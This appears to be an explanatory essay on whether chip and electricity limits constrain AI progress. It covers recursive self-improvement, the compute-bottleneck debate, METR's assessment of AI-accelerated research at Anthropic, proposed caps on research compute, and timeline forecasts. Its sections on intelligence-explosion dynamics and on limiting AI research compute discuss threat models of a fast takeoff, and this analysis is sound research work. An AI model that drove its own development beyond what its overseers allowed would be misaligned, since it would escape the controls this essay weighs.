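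The comparison exaggerates the difference, as Tech Trenches itself warns, because solar panels reach their rated power only in bright sun, and panels in a western desert can't supply a data center in Shanghai until a power line connects them. But even if the new Chinese equipment averages only a sixth of its rated power, it would produce 72 gigawatts, more than Goldman Sachs expects all data centers in the United States combined to draw in 2027.

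China has not been able to turn this electricity into an equal amount of computing. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's Ascend chips, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Cheap, plentiful power lets Chinese companies make up for less efficient chips by running more of them, but they still have to get the chips. American companies have better access to chips but wait longer for the electricity to run them.

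## Whether AI can speed up its own development without more hardware

Shortages of chips and electricity limit how fast a company can add computing power, but not how much it can get out of the chips it already has. Better methods already reduce the training compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year, and people have so far directed most of the research behind them. If AI took over that research, progress might become much faster without new data centers. The slow growth of hardware would then give people little protection against a sudden takeoff. The usual objection is that AI research needs chips too, because researchers have to test their ideas.

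### The software feedback loop

Software here means everything, apart from the chips, that determines how capable a model is and how much it costs to run. It includes the model's design, its training data, the training method and the programs that carry out the calculations. To improve it, a researcher thinks of a change, writes the code, trains small models with and without the change, and compares them. If the change helps, the company tests it on larger models and then uses it in its next model.

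The feedback loop starts when AI does enough of this work to speed it up. Suppose a company's chips can run 10,000 copies of a model that is as good as a human researcher. If those copies find a way to run the model equally well with half the computation, the same chips can run 20,000 copies, which can then look for the next improvement. An improvement might instead make each copy smarter or faster. Either way, the company increases its research capacity without buying more chips.

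AI could also speed up its own development by improving hardware, but this would take longer than improving software. A company can copy a better training program to all its data centers within a day, whereas a better chip design doesn't improve the millions of chips already installed. A manufacturer still has to make the new chip, package it with memory and deliver it. AI might also help produce more chips, for example by controlling robots that build factories, but a new chip factory takes four or five years to build today.

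People often call such feedback recursive self-improvement. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, warn in a July 2026 post for METR that people use the term to mean very different things. OpenAI defines it as AI accelerating the development of future AI, a process that has already begun. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses it only for an AI that designs and develops its own successor without human involvement, and no company has reported one.

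### When the loop accelerates

A feedback loop can also slow down, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Progress speeds up only if the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles. Progress speeds up if *r* is greater than 1.

To see why, suppose that AI does all the research, that research needs only labor, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Each later doubling then takes 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup> times as long as the one before.

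| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |

With an *r* of 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than 21 months. That is impossible, so something the calculation leaves out, such as a physical limit on software efficiency, would have to stop the process. With an *r* of 0.5, the AI workforce keeps growing but progress keeps slowing.

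In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson, now at the research group Forethought, considers the returns to software research comfortably high enough for an explosion, unless a lack of compute prevents it. But the underlying measurements are poor. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten. An error that large could easily move *r* from one side of 1 to the other.

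AI could also speed up research a great deal without passing this test. The blog post *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a technical note on the Alignment Forum that assumes an *r* of 0.7 and no growth in compute. Under those assumptions, the first year after the full automation of AI research still brings 3.5 years' worth of progress. Replacing human researchers with a much larger number of AIs produces a burst of improvements, and progress slows only as further improvements get harder. People trying to adapt would have a difficult year even if no intelligence explosion followed.

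### The compute-bottleneck objection

These calculations treat research as thinking alone, but researchers often cannot tell whether a change will help until they have trained a model with it. If a company has ten times as many researchers and the same number of chips, each researcher has a tenth as much compute for experiments.

Economists have a formula for production that needs two inputs, which they usually apply to workers and machinery. For AI research it is

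*Y* = [*aK*<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − *a*)*L*<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>,

where *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is research compute (the part of a company's compute that it spends on experiments) and *L* is research labor, whether human or AI. The number *a* sets how much weight compute has compared with labor. The number ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. If today's values of *K* and *L* are both 1, today's pace is also 1.

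When ρ is very close to 0, the formula becomes *K*<sup>*a*</sup>*L*<sup>1−*a*</sup>. With *a* = 0.5, ten times as much labor multiplies the pace by the square root of ten, or about 3.2, and more labor always raises it further. When ρ is negative, *L*<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks toward zero as labor grows, so with *K* = 1 the pace cannot exceed *a*<sup>1/ρ</sup>. The table shows how much faster software would improve with *a* = 0.5 and no extra compute.

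| ρ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If ρ is −1, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could only double the pace. Davidson reports that economists' estimates for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit the speed-up to somewhere between about 2 and 100 times. Epoch AI has used −0.4, from a 2014 study of American manufacturing by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, to argue that a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. A company near its limit would also slow down over time, because each new idea takes more experiments to find and the number of chips stays the same.

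The first column shows why experience so far can hardly settle which value of ρ is right. With ten times the labor, the pace rises 2.4-fold if ρ is −0.4 and 3.2-fold if it is near 0, and nobody can measure software progress precisely enough to tell those apart with confidence. With unlimited labor, the result is a sixfold speed-up if ρ is −0.4 and an explosion if it is near 0, but a company would find out which was right only after it had automated most of its research.

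### Estimating ρ from what AI companies buy

Estimates from factories may have little to do with AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore collected figures on what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024.

Compute became much cheaper over those years, while researchers' wages did not. A company that can easily substitute compute for researchers would then buy far more compute per researcher, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions would keep the same ratio. Economists measure this response by the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If the elasticity is below 1, ρ is negative and there is a ceiling.

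Whitfill and Wu made the calculation in two ways and got opposite answers. When they counted research compute in raw operations, they estimated an elasticity of about 2.6, which means that if the relative price of compute halved, companies would use about six times as much of it per researcher. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6, so there would be no ceiling.

In their other calculation, they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models. These experiments have become more expensive as models have grown, even though each computing operation has become cheaper. This approach gave an estimated elasticity of about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run more large experiments.

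Whitfill and Wu lean toward the calculation with large experiments and conclude that compute could be a major bottleneck, but they do not put much weight on that conclusion. They had data on only four companies over a decade, and some of it was guesswork. For example, they had only one figure for the ratio of research compute to training compute, for OpenAI in 2024, and assumed it held for every company in every year. If companies changed that ratio as models grew, the estimate for large experiments could be badly wrong.

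### Davidson's replies

Davidson doubts that any estimate based on past data applies to an explosion. In the data that economists use, the ratio of labor to capital typically varies only about twofold, whereas an explosion would multiply research labor by thousands or more. Those data also cover the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one, and their median answer was six times.

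He also notes that estimates of ρ over longer periods tend to be closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that businesses cannot make good use of extra workers at first, but later find ways of working that need less machinery per worker. That usually takes years or decades. Davidson thinks that fast-thinking AIs might reorganize research in days or weeks, for instance by designing better experiments and stopping unpromising ones early.

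He gives more weight to the point that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. The feedback loop would then increase both inputs, whereas the objection depends on one staying fixed.

Finally, Davidson doubts the ceilings themselves. He finds it implausible that an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could not speed up software progress at least tenfold, and he doubts any ceiling below thirtyfold. He bases this on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, and admits that a skeptic could reasonably accept a low ceiling.

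Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In Forethought's simulation, progress levels off at about 30 times today's pace if ρ is −0.2, but reaches about 300 times if ρ is −0.1. Davidson says the exact value within his range matters little until AI has multiplied research labor about 100,000-fold. That overstates his case, since with 1,000 times the labor, the speed-up is already three times as large when ρ is near 0 as when it is −0.2.

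Overall, he estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance of a software explosion. He defines this as effective training compute (training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods) growing at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. At a sixfold annual gain, the same improvement would take more than six years.

### Advances that need large models

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* weakens the reply about experiments that need less computing. Its example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it works. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so it did not look very useful. It became crucial once models were much larger. A million AIs restricted to small experiments might have tried the same idea and rejected it.

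According to Epoch AI, much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of innovations like this, which help more when a model uses more training compute. Some progress that researchers attribute to software would then be due to larger training runs, and it would slow down if the amount of hardware stopped growing, however many AI researchers a company had. Epoch AI also suggests that most software progress may come from better data. That would support Davidson's case if AI can write and select training data without many large experiments.

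Davidson answers that the number of experiments near the size of the best models has fallen considerably over ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet progress has not slowed. This shows that developers can manage with fewer large experiments. But the experiments they did run kept getting bigger, so it does not show what would happen if experiments stopped getting bigger.

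Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI think the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize. They say experiments are now the best way to get better evidence. For instance, a company could halve the compute of some research teams for a few months and see how much less they achieved.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR, which from August 12 to October 29, 2026, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, conducted about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Its staff saw test scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, headcounts, and records of Anthropic's spending on running AI agents.

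METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8).

Unreleased models made the change easier to see. As thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, with only public models, one could argue that progress had jumped once without lasting acceleration. The result surprised several experts, including METR's own team. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 percent this year.

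The twofold figure is uncertain. METR would not be surprised by a true value of 1.3 or 3, and other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4-fold. To explain the difference, METR suggests that Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If Anthropic's earlier progress looked unusually slow, a return to normal would look like an acceleration. The index also concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, so it may overstate progress on work that calls for judgment.

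METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. It is less sure about late 2025, when other factors probably played a large part. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly helps people do research and does not yet do it alone, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

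METR looked for limits on new methods, data, training compute and compute for experiments, and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months. However, METR is not confident in this view, which changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. He said that publishing what was driving the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would give other developers "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His concern is reasonable, but the 80 percent figure remains METR's judgment, and little public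 evidence supports it.

METR also assessed Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on November 10 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

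### How much more the researchers get done

AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double overall progress, as Cotra (2026) works out step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

The first step separates the contribution of software from that of training compute, which also improves models but grew no faster than before. Epoch AI's figures imply a combined gain of 24-fold in a usual year, with fourfold from training compute and sixfold from software. Two years of progress in one would therefore be a 576-fold gain. If training compute still contributed only fourfold, software would have to contribute 144-fold, which takes about 2.8 times as many doublings as sixfold. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and uses a range of two to three times.

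She then applies the production formula with ρ near 0 and equal weights, which means labor has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or about four- to ninefold. She raises this to perhaps tenfold because Anthropic has been using up the easier improvements faster than before. Anthropic staff who use the company's best internal model say they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they reported with an earlier model. METR collected these answers through interviews and informal Slack polls, and warns that they are hard to interpret.

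Other researchers estimate that doubling the speed of progress would take less help from AI. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR in July 2026, guessed that researchers would need to be about 3.5 times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt calculated that a fourfold productivity gain would speed up progress about 1.75-fold. He thought at the time that AI was very unlikely to be raising productivity at Anthropic that much.

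If Anthropic's research compute had stayed the same, the assessment would also help estimate ρ. A ρ of −1 would be impossible if software progress had really sped up 2.8-fold, because it would limit the speed-up to twofold. A ρ of −0.2 would still be possible, but a threefold speed-up would then take about 12 times the labor instead of 9. However, Anthropic has been buying chips quickly, so the assessment can't be used to estimate ρ without knowing how much of the new compute went to research.

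### Research at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more detail about what AI does in research, but has not estimated how much faster its models are improving. According to its November 2026 report, agents completed 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 13 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of assignments that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 percent of those that involved launching one.

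OpenAI warned that researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to hand over, which could explain part of the rise, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la...* (2026). These rates cover only the work that people at the company delegate.

People still supply most of the ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers responsible for pretraining (the main stage of learning from text) credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, one of them said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had identified key insights. Another had an idea that began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training credited all the ideas they named to people. Some complained that the agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that people have to review closely. But one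 researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead in ideas for long.

Anthropic's own figures are similar. Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI does at least large chunks of the work in more than 90 percent of the research, but Anthropic says it is not fully autonomous in any part the company measures. AI does a large and growing share of the labor in the feedback loop, but people still decide most of what to try.

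An OpenAI survey helps check the claims about productivity. The company asked researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount. If losing 40 percent of the staff is about as bad as losing the agents, six people with agents do about as much as ten without them. Each person would then be about 1.7 times as productive, far less than 12 times.

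The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different companies, and people may not want to tell their employer that they could do without half their colleagues. But asking people what they would give up probably produces more careful answers than asking how productive they feel. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a smaller share of their compute than of their colleagues, which suggests that many of them already find compute scarce.

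OpenAI said in its September report that compute could become a tighter constraint as other bottlenecks ease, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August. OpenAI said this coincided with both heavier use of Codex and more available compute, so its figures do not show how much of the increase was due to AI.

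### Tadepalli's reply

Karthik Tadepalli raised the same problem about Anthropic on November 28. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. But training compute is only what produces the finished models, and a company could increase the compute it uses for research much faster. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that Anthropic had a strong reason to do so, because researchers who use AI can write many more experiments and need chips to run them.

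His calculation uses a model of Greenblatt's, in which software progress is proportional to

(research labor)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research compute)<sup>0.45</sup>.

This is the production formula with ρ near 0 and slightly more weight on labor. If AI makes researchers four times as productive and the company then quadruples its research compute, software progress speeds up by 4<sup>0.55</sup> × 4<sup>0.45</sup>, or fourfold. Measured in doublings, the extra labor accounts for 55 percent of this speedup and the extra compute for 45 percent. METR attributes 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Splitting that 80 percent the same way gives 44 percent of the total to AI, which is less than half, and 36 percent to compute.

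The calculation assumes that Anthropic could get the extra compute at a constant price per chip, which is doubtful in a year when it was rationing customers' usage. If AI made researchers four times as productive but Anthropic could only double its research compute, AI would account for about 71 percent of the combined speed-up, or 57 percent of the total acceleration. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so a large rise in research compute is plausible, but the company has not published a figure for it.

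METR and Tadepalli may also disagree less than it seems from their percentages. If researchers without AI could not have written enough experiments to use all the new chips, the extra compute was useful only because of AI, and METR could fairly credit AI with the whole effect. Tadepalli's split is more useful for predicting what would happen if the compute stopped growing.

### Rules on research compute

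Tadepalli thinks his result favors rules that restrict research compute. In Greenblatt's model, if AI makes researchers ten times as productive and research compute also grows tenfold, software improves ten times as fast. If a rule freezes research compute, software improves 10<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 3.5, times as fast. The rule would prevent much of the acceleration, but software would still make about three and a half years of ordinary progress in the first year.

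How well such a rule works depends on ρ. If ρ were −1 and the weights were equal, a freeze would keep the speed-up below twofold no matter how good the AI became. If ρ were near 0, there would be no ceiling, and the feedback loop could still accelerate. A limit on research compute would therefore be least effective when the loop is most dangerous. It could still delay the later stages, which might give safety researchers some of the time that Amodei and Pachocki asked for.

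A fixed limit would also weaken over time if Davidson is right that better software lets experiments use less computing power. At the recent rate of improvement, a company could run about six times as many experiments of a given capability on the same chips each year. Regulators would have to lower the limit regularly to hold the number of experiments steady. Large experiments would be easier to control, since a run on tens of thousands of chips is harder to hide than one on a hundred.

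Restricting chip purchases would not be enough, because a company can use the same chips for experiments, training or customers. A company that uses a quarter of its compute for research could quadruple its experiments without buying more chips, by shutting everything else down. Regulators would need to know how companies use their chips. Anthropic has proposed that AI companies track how much of their compute goes to AI research, which would give regulators a starting point and help test Tadepalli's estimate.

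## What the limits imply for the date of general AI and the scale of its use

The limited supply of chips and electricity implies that general AI is far off only if general AI needs much more compute than anyone will have in the coming years. People who argue from these limits often leave that premise unstated. It is also the hardest part of their argument to defend, because nobody has built a general AI and measured how much compute it needs.

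How long computing limits could delay general AI depends heavily on how much compute its training takes. If it takes 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, a single one-gigawatt data center with Nvidia's Rubin chips could do it in about four months. If it takes 10<sup>35</sup>, even the largest run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 would be too small by a factor of 500,000. If compute then grew 2.5-fold a year and methods did not improve, developers would need another 14 years to close that gap.

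### The human brain as a test case

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a gigawatt could power 50 million brains. This shows that no physical law prevents general intelligence from running on very little power.

It is harder to estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to match the brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The one he relied on most takes the number of signals that cross the connections between neurons each second, somewhere between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup>, and multiplies it by the number of operations needed to imitate the effect of one signal, which might be 1 to 100. That gives a range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second. Another method starts with the computation that computers use to do the job of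 one part of the brain, such as early visual processing, and scales it up to the whole brain. A third derives an upper bound from the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy that physics requires for erasing a bit of information.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second is enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 10<sup>21</sup>. He warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on this and that his numbers are tentative.

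One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so by Carlsmith's best guess a single chip is fast enough to match a human brain. The one-gigawatt Rubin site has the computing power of about 2.4 million H100s, so it could match two brains even if each required 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second.

Chips still use more electricity than the brain for the same amount of computing, but the gap may be small enough to close. A Rubin chip needs about 340 watts for every 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, 17 times as much as the brain if Carlsmith's best guess of the brain's computing power is right. If chips keep becoming 40 percent more efficient each year, as they have recently, they would catch up in about eight years. But if the brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, it is 1,700 times as efficient as the chip, and if it does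 10<sup>13</sup>, the chip is already more efficient.

Dettmers put the figure much higher in 2015, arguing that the brain needs at least 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP per second. He thought this put a technological singularity out of reach this century. He multiplied the number of connections on each neuron by the number of branches that receive them, as if a computer had to work out the effect of every connection on every branch. A program could probably add up the signals on each branch first and pass on only the total, which would take far fewer operations. His estimate is also for copying the way the brain works, and an AI may reach the same results with less computation.

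None of this means anyone knows how to build a general AI. Carlsmith assumed ample memory, fast connections and the right software, and said the software might be very hard to create. Training also takes far more computation than running the trained system. His example is an image classifier that used about 10<sup>10</sup> operations to label a picture and a billion times as many during training.

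The brain is a poor guide to how much computation is needed to train general AI. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, a person's brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> by the age of 30. Meta used 40 times that to train Llama 3.1, which was nowhere near general AI. Developers may lack a method of learning as good as the brain's, in which case the obstacle is ideas rather than chips. Or perhaps the comparison should include the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain, in which case the computation required could be far beyond any data center. The strong form of the contrary view depends on something like the second explanation, and the success of models trained with much less computation is evidence against that explanation.

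### Whether AI could design more efficient minds

In May 2026 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued that AI's need for compute should restrain a takeoff. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence, replied that AI could design far more efficient minds.

The brain supports Soares's view that such minds are possible. It uses little power and also learns from little data. A person who heard or read 100,000 words a day for 30 years would take in about a billion words, while developers train language models on roughly ten thousand times as many.

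But finding a better design may take a long time. Evolution found the brain by trying out whole animals over a very long time, and AI researchers, whether human or AI, usually have to train models to find out whether an idea works. If AI needs scarce chips for that search, Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that limited compute slows it down. Once the search succeeds, the limit could end abruptly, because a design that needs a hundredth of the computation would let a company run a hundred times as many copies on the same chips.

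So the two disagree mainly about how many experiments a capable AI researcher would need to reach a much more efficient design. This is the compute-bottleneck dispute again, and there is little evidence on it. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck at Anthropic over the next 12 months, which slightly favors Soares, but METR was not confident in that finding.

### A compute-based forecast that came out too late

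Ajeya Cotra tried to supply the missing premise with numbers in her 2020 *Biological Anchors* report for Open Philanthropy. She made five guesses at the compute needed to train a general AI, several of them based on the brain, and weighted them by how plausible she found them. Then she estimated how fast effective compute (compute multiplied by the gains from better methods) would grow. Her forecast date is when the available effective compute reaches the amount needed.

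Her forecast centered on the 2050s. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander concludes that this now looks about twenty years too late, even though most of her assumptions have held up. She came close on how much companies would spend and how quickly chips would get cheaper. Her big mistake was expecting AI methods to improve by only about 30 percent a year. A 2025 review of a later version of the model, using data from Epoch AI, put the real figure at about 200 percent.

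Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, a 44-fold drop in seven years. She assumed slower progress for general AI because researchers could not yet work on it directly. Later research found that measured progress can be ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones, because researchers have already made most of the possible improvements on the easy ones.

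The table shows how much this assumption matters if general AI takes a trillion times the effective compute of the best model of 2020 and the compute itself grows 3.6-fold a year.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time for a trillionfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra's assumption) | 4.7-fold | 18 years |
| 3-fold (the 2025 review) | 10.8-fold | 12 years |
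| 6-fold (Epoch AI's more recent estimate) | 21.6-fold | 9 years |

Counting from 2020, the dates are 2038, 2032 and 2029. The trillion is only an illustration, and a requirement a thousand times as large would add two to five years. Anyone who infers a distant date from chip supply alone leaves out the factor that contributed most to the error in the best-known forecast of this kind.

### How slower growth in compute shifts a forecast

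Compute still matters despite Cotra's miss, since a slowdown in chips could also slow the discovery of better methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate how large the combined effect might be in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They start from the fact that METR's time horizon and the compute used for research and training both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025.

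In their model, the time horizon depends on effective training compute. Better methods come from experiments, and experiments use compute. If compute grows more slowly, training runs therefore grow more slowly and methods also improve more slowly. The result is a simple rule:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth).

The growth rate here is the number of doublings per year. If compute goes from quadrupling every year to doubling every year, its growth rate halves, and a horizon that used to double every 7 months will take 14 months to double.

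Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which its compute grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterward. If compute kept growing at the historical rate, AI would succeed at month-long tasks half the time in 2029. With the slowdown, it would reach that success rate in 2033. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay would be seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth they require comes after the slowdown starts.

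As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose developers used nearly the same methods for every size. Multiplying training compute by a given factor multiplied the time horizon by a roughly constant factor, as the rule requires, though the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models. They do not consider this decisive.

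The rule depends on the assumption that experiments, not researchers, limit the discovery of better methods. This assumption rules out a software feedback loop from the start. An appendix adds research labor to the model, and in that version the horizon can keep growing without more compute as long as the supply of labor grows, which AI agents could provide.

Events since then have not fitted the rule well. METR's November figure of 3.6 months is about half the old doubling time, so compute should have doubled about twice as often, growing around sixteenfold a year instead of fourfold. Spending on compute at OpenAI and Anthropic has grown only three- or fourfold. METR's new tasks make the comparison with the old trend imperfect, and the companies may have shifted chips from other uses to research. Still, the most likely explanation is that something besides compute sped up progress, such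 as reinforcement learning or the help AI now gives to researchers.

The faster trend also changes which milestones a slowdown could delay. Going from 27 hours to a month of full-time work, about 170 hours, takes a little over two and a half doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach the one-month mark around September 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projections begins. A shortage that starts in 2028 can delay only later milestones, which might include reliable work on projects that take people years.

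### By 2030 or much later

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, uses the limits on compute to argue for an early date. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of general AI by 2030, and that if it did not come by about then, it would probably come much later. He expected four sources of progress to continue through 2028: larger training runs on text, reinforcement learning, more compute at inference, and better software for running models as agents. All four need inputs that have been growing much faster than the economy and cannot do so for long.

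By Epoch AI's estimates, more compute and better methods together multiply effective compute 24-fold a year. Four more years at that rate would multiply it about 330,000 times. Suppose that after 2030 compute grows only 1.5-fold a year and methods improve only twofold a year for lack of experiments. Effective compute would then grow threefold a year, and the same increase again would take almost 12 years. If each tenfold increase is equally likely to be the one that produces general AI, general AI is nearly three times as likely to arrive in any given year before 2030 as in any given year after it.

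On this view, the limits barely change the early dates for general AI but spread the later ones over a longer period. A forecaster can therefore accept every bottleneck in chips and electricity and still expect general AI soon. Epoch AI argues in *AI 2030* that the current growth in compute, investment and energy can feasibly continue until 2030, and the first half of Todd's argument requires only that.

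The second half of the argument is weaker. If methods kept improving sixfold a year after 2030 because AI had taken over much of the research, effective compute would grow ninefold a year. The second 330,000-fold increase would then take less than six years instead of 12, so "much later" would mean only a few years. The argument also assumes that more effective compute eventually produces general AI. Someone who thinks today's methods lack something essential has no reason to expect general AI by 2030, however fast the data centers grow.

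### Current forecasts and what they forecast

The main forecasts cover dates two decades apart, partly because they are about different things.

| Forecaster | What would have to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
| Todd, spring 2026 | Something like general AI | 2029–2030, or 2027–2028 if progress accelerates |
| Demis Hassabis | AI with all the cognitive abilities people have | Around 2030 |
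| Prediction markets and compute-based models | Varies | 2030s |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 (median) |

In October 2025, OpenAI announced its target of building an automated AI researcher, and it repeated the target in its September 2026 report on research acceleration. Such a system need not be able to run a law firm or teach a class, so OpenAI could meet the target without having general AI under most definitions. Meeting it would matter more for how fast AI advanced afterward.

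When Todd gave his dates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he thought it was too early to tell whether progress was speeding up. METR later found a twofold acceleration at Anthropic, which, if it lasts, points toward the earlier pair of dates.

Sarma and colleagues report that the median date in the researchers' survey was 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. The date for full automation of labor moved by 48 years. Asking about the same milestone in different words can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. Researchers whose answers change this much in a year and depend so heavily on wording probably do not have a firm view of the date.

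### How past forecasts have done

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared recent forecasts, including his own, with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. The general public and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected too little. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have predicted progress well.

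| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
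| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |

Todd predicted faster progress on both benchmarks than most forecasters did, but actual progress was much faster still. He explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test as a small step, although on a steady exponential trend it represents as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

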